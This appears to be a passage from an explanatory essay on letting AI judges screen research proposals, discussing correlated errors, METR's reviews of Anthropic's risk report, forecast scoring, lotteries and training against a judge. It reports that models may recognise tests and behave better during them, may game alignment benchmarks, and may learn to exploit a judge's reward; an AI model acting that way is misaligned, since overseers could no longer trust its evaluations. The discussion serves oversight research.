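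The reply is a good reason to let a machine judge check whether an experiment can answer its own question. It is a weaker reason to let the judge choose between two sound experiments, because that choice often depends on which result would be more informative about a laboratory's next system. Drug developers face a similar uncertainty, but they can usually test a drug on a limited number of people before millions take it.

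The NeurIPS experiments and Si and colleagues' study of executed ideas suggest that humans also steer research poorly. A machine judge only has to do better than humans, and refusing to use one would leave the weaknesses in human judgment in place.

A fair comparison, however, has to consider the whole system as well as the accuracy of each choice. Suppose five laboratories consider the same important but unfashionable proposal. If each relies on its own researchers, who independently recognise its value with a probability of 0.3, the probability that at least one laboratory pursues it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If all five use the same machine judge, which recognises its value with a probability of 0.5, that probability is only 50%, because they all get the same verdict. All five are then about three times as likely to reject the proposal, even though the machine judge is more accurate than each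 laboratory's researchers. The advantage of human judgment shrinks if the researchers share the same prejudices, and laboratories could recover some of it by using different machine judges.

### How outsiders assessed Anthropic's evidence

People already have to judge bodies of evidence like the one Bowkis and colleagues describe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out eight main claims about the risk that misaligned models will cause a catastrophe. One is that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. The company supports this claim with its experience of earlier models and of deliberately adversarial training, the details of how it trained the new models, and its alignment tests.

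These sources of evidence may not be independent. If models often recognise tests and behave better during them, both the tests of the new models and the experience with the old ones could be misleading. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, so machine judgment is already a small part of the process.

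In October, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems and their risks, published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

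Their agreement matters less than the reason for it, which is that the models have limited ability. That reason will stop being reassuring as models improve. Developers would then have to rely on the parts of the argument that Jurkovic and colleagues found weakest, just as the plan for automated alignment began to use more capable agents. Their review was fairly light, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions.

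An earlier review shows how outsiders can catch errors in combining evidence. In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument from February that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because METR's own tests, and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field, had since provided better evidence. Experience after release had corrected a weak argument, which is the kind of feedback that Bowkis and colleagues fear alignment will lack. Relying on that feedback was safe only because the model was too weak to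 cause the harm in question.

METR had much more access when it returned to the subject in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. But even with more evidence, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other scientists can't fully check METR's reasoning.

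Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control. Good results on alignment benchmarks are hard to interpret because training may have taught the models to game them. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions. A laboratory could do the same for its machine judge by publishing the scores, the reasons for them and the rejected proposals, though commercial secrecy would be an obstacle here too.

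### When the judge is an adviser

A machine judge that only advises needs the fewest safeguards, mainly to keep researchers thinking independently. A laboratory could ask researchers to record their own ratings before they see the judge's, and hide the judge's scores on a random share of proposals. If researchers made worse decisions when they saw the scores, the laboratory would know the advice was doing harm.

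It could also ask the judge for forecasts that somebody can check later. Instead of rating a proposal 8 out of 10, the judge would give the probability that a method will reduce deception by a stated amount on a new test. The Brier score is a common way to grade such forecasts:

(p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the method works and 0.49 if it fails. Forecasters get the best average score by stating the probability they believe.

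The laboratory would have to wait for many results before it could tell a useful judge from an uninformative one. A judge that always forecasts 70% or 30%, with accurate probabilities, averages a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better), while one that always answers 50% gets 0.25. It takes about 80 results before that difference exceeds the usual margin of error. Forecasts about rare breakthroughs would take far longer to check, and a question such as whether a theory will apply to superintelligent AI may have no answer until it is too late. Researchers have tested forecasts of whether published studies will replicate, and prediction markets in the social sciences have been right roughly seven times in ten. Using scored forecasts to decide which projects to fund is still mostly a proposal.

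### When the judge is a filter

The easiest way to partially check a filter is for researchers to read a random sample of the proposals it rejects. Suppose the laboratory's judge rejects 95 of 100 proposals, and four of the rejected ones are very good. A random sample of ten rejected proposals will include at least one of the four 36% of the time. If the laboratory repeats the check on ten similar batches, the samples will include at least one very good proposal 99% of the time.

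A check of rejected proposals can look reassuring and still miss several good ones. If researchers read 60 rejected proposals and find none worth running, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the rejected ones are good. But 5% of 95 rejected proposals is nearly five, enough to fill every place the laboratory has. The check also depends on the readers recognising good proposals, and they may share the judge's blind spots. Conferences have run similar checks by giving papers to two committees and tracing what happened to rejected ones, but routinely checking a random sample of rejected research ideas has mainly been suggested rather than done.

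Running some of the rejected proposals gives better evidence but uses up places. The table compares four ways of filling five places from a hundred proposals, using the bell-curve calculation and a judge whose scores correlate at 0.59 with quality. Quality is in standard deviations above the average proposal. The last column is for an idea that the judge scores five standard deviations too high.

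| How the laboratory fills five places | Average quality | Chance of running the proposal ranked last | Chance of running the overrated idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five highest scores | 1.2 | 0% | nearly 100% |
| Four highest scores, one drawn from the rest | 1.0 | 1% | nearly 100% |
| Five drawn from the top twenty | 0.8 | 0% | about 25% |
| Five drawn from all hundred | 0 | 5% | 5% |

Filling one place in each batch with a randomly drawn rejected proposal reduces the judge's benefit by about a sixth, but it lets the laboratory see how rejected proposals turn out. After ten batches, the laboratory would have results for forty proposals that the judge chose and ten that it rejected. With this judge, the chosen proposals should be better by about 1.3 standard deviations, give or take 0.7. That difference would be enough to distinguish the judge from a useless one, if the laboratory could measure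 the quality of the results. The laboratory still wouldn't know whether the judge had missed a rare breakthrough, because ten random draws would almost certainly miss it too.

Filling all five places at random from the top twenty gives up about a third of the benefit but protects better against overrated ideas, because a proposal already in the top twenty gains nothing from a higher score. A partial lottery makes most sense when the judge can recognise weak proposals but can't rank strong ones, as Cortes and Lawrence found with NeurIPS reviewers. It doesn't help an unfashionable proposal that the judge puts in the bottom eighty.

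Science funders have tried partial lotteries. Since 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded some grants for exploratory research by lottery from the applications that assessors judge suitable. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany tried a lottery alongside its jury's choices, and the Swiss National Science Foundation can draw lots between applications that its panels can't tell apart in quality. These schemes show that lotteries are workable but provide little evidence on whether the resulting research is better.

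Unfashionable proposals need a reserved share of the laboratory's resources, which would go to risky projects or to those on which people and machine judges disagree most. The laboratory could also let a single researcher choose one project that everybody else rejects. Among funders, the US National Institutes of Health has a programme for high-risk research, and the Villum Foundation in Denmark has let individual reviewers secure funding for a project that their colleagues did not favour. It is hard to tell how well such schemes work, because they attract different applicants from ordinary grants. For a laboratory, the most useful disputed projects may be those that test an assumption behind many other projects, as in the example of the ten studies. Such projects could score badly with a judge that values new methods, even if they are quite likely to succeed.

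### When the judge provides the training signal

These safeguards weaken when the judge's scores train the model that writes the proposals, because a random sample or a lottery cannot recover good ideas that the model has stopped writing. Besides technical defences against over-optimisation, the laboratory would need proposals that the judge has not shaped, which could come from its own researchers and from a copy of the model saved before the training. Experts could then compare these with the trained model's proposals without knowing which were which. If they increasingly preferred the proposals from outside the training, the laboratory would have a reason to stop the training.

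Capping the reward would apply the idea of a partial lottery to training. Once a proposal passed a set score, a higher score would not increase the model's reward, which would weaken the incentive to search for features that the judge wildly overrates. But the cap would also weaken the incentive to write an outstanding proposal instead of an adequate one, and the model could still learn to exploit the judge to reach the cap.

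Science funding offers little guidance on training a model against a judge. Applicants learn what panels like over years, from a handful of decisions by different people, while a model in training can get thousands of verdicts from the same judge in a day. Before using a judge this way, a laboratory could run a trial on research problems that people solved after the judge's training data ended, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest for testing agents generally. It would train a model against the judge and then check whether the model's proposals moved towards the solutions that worked or only got higher scores.
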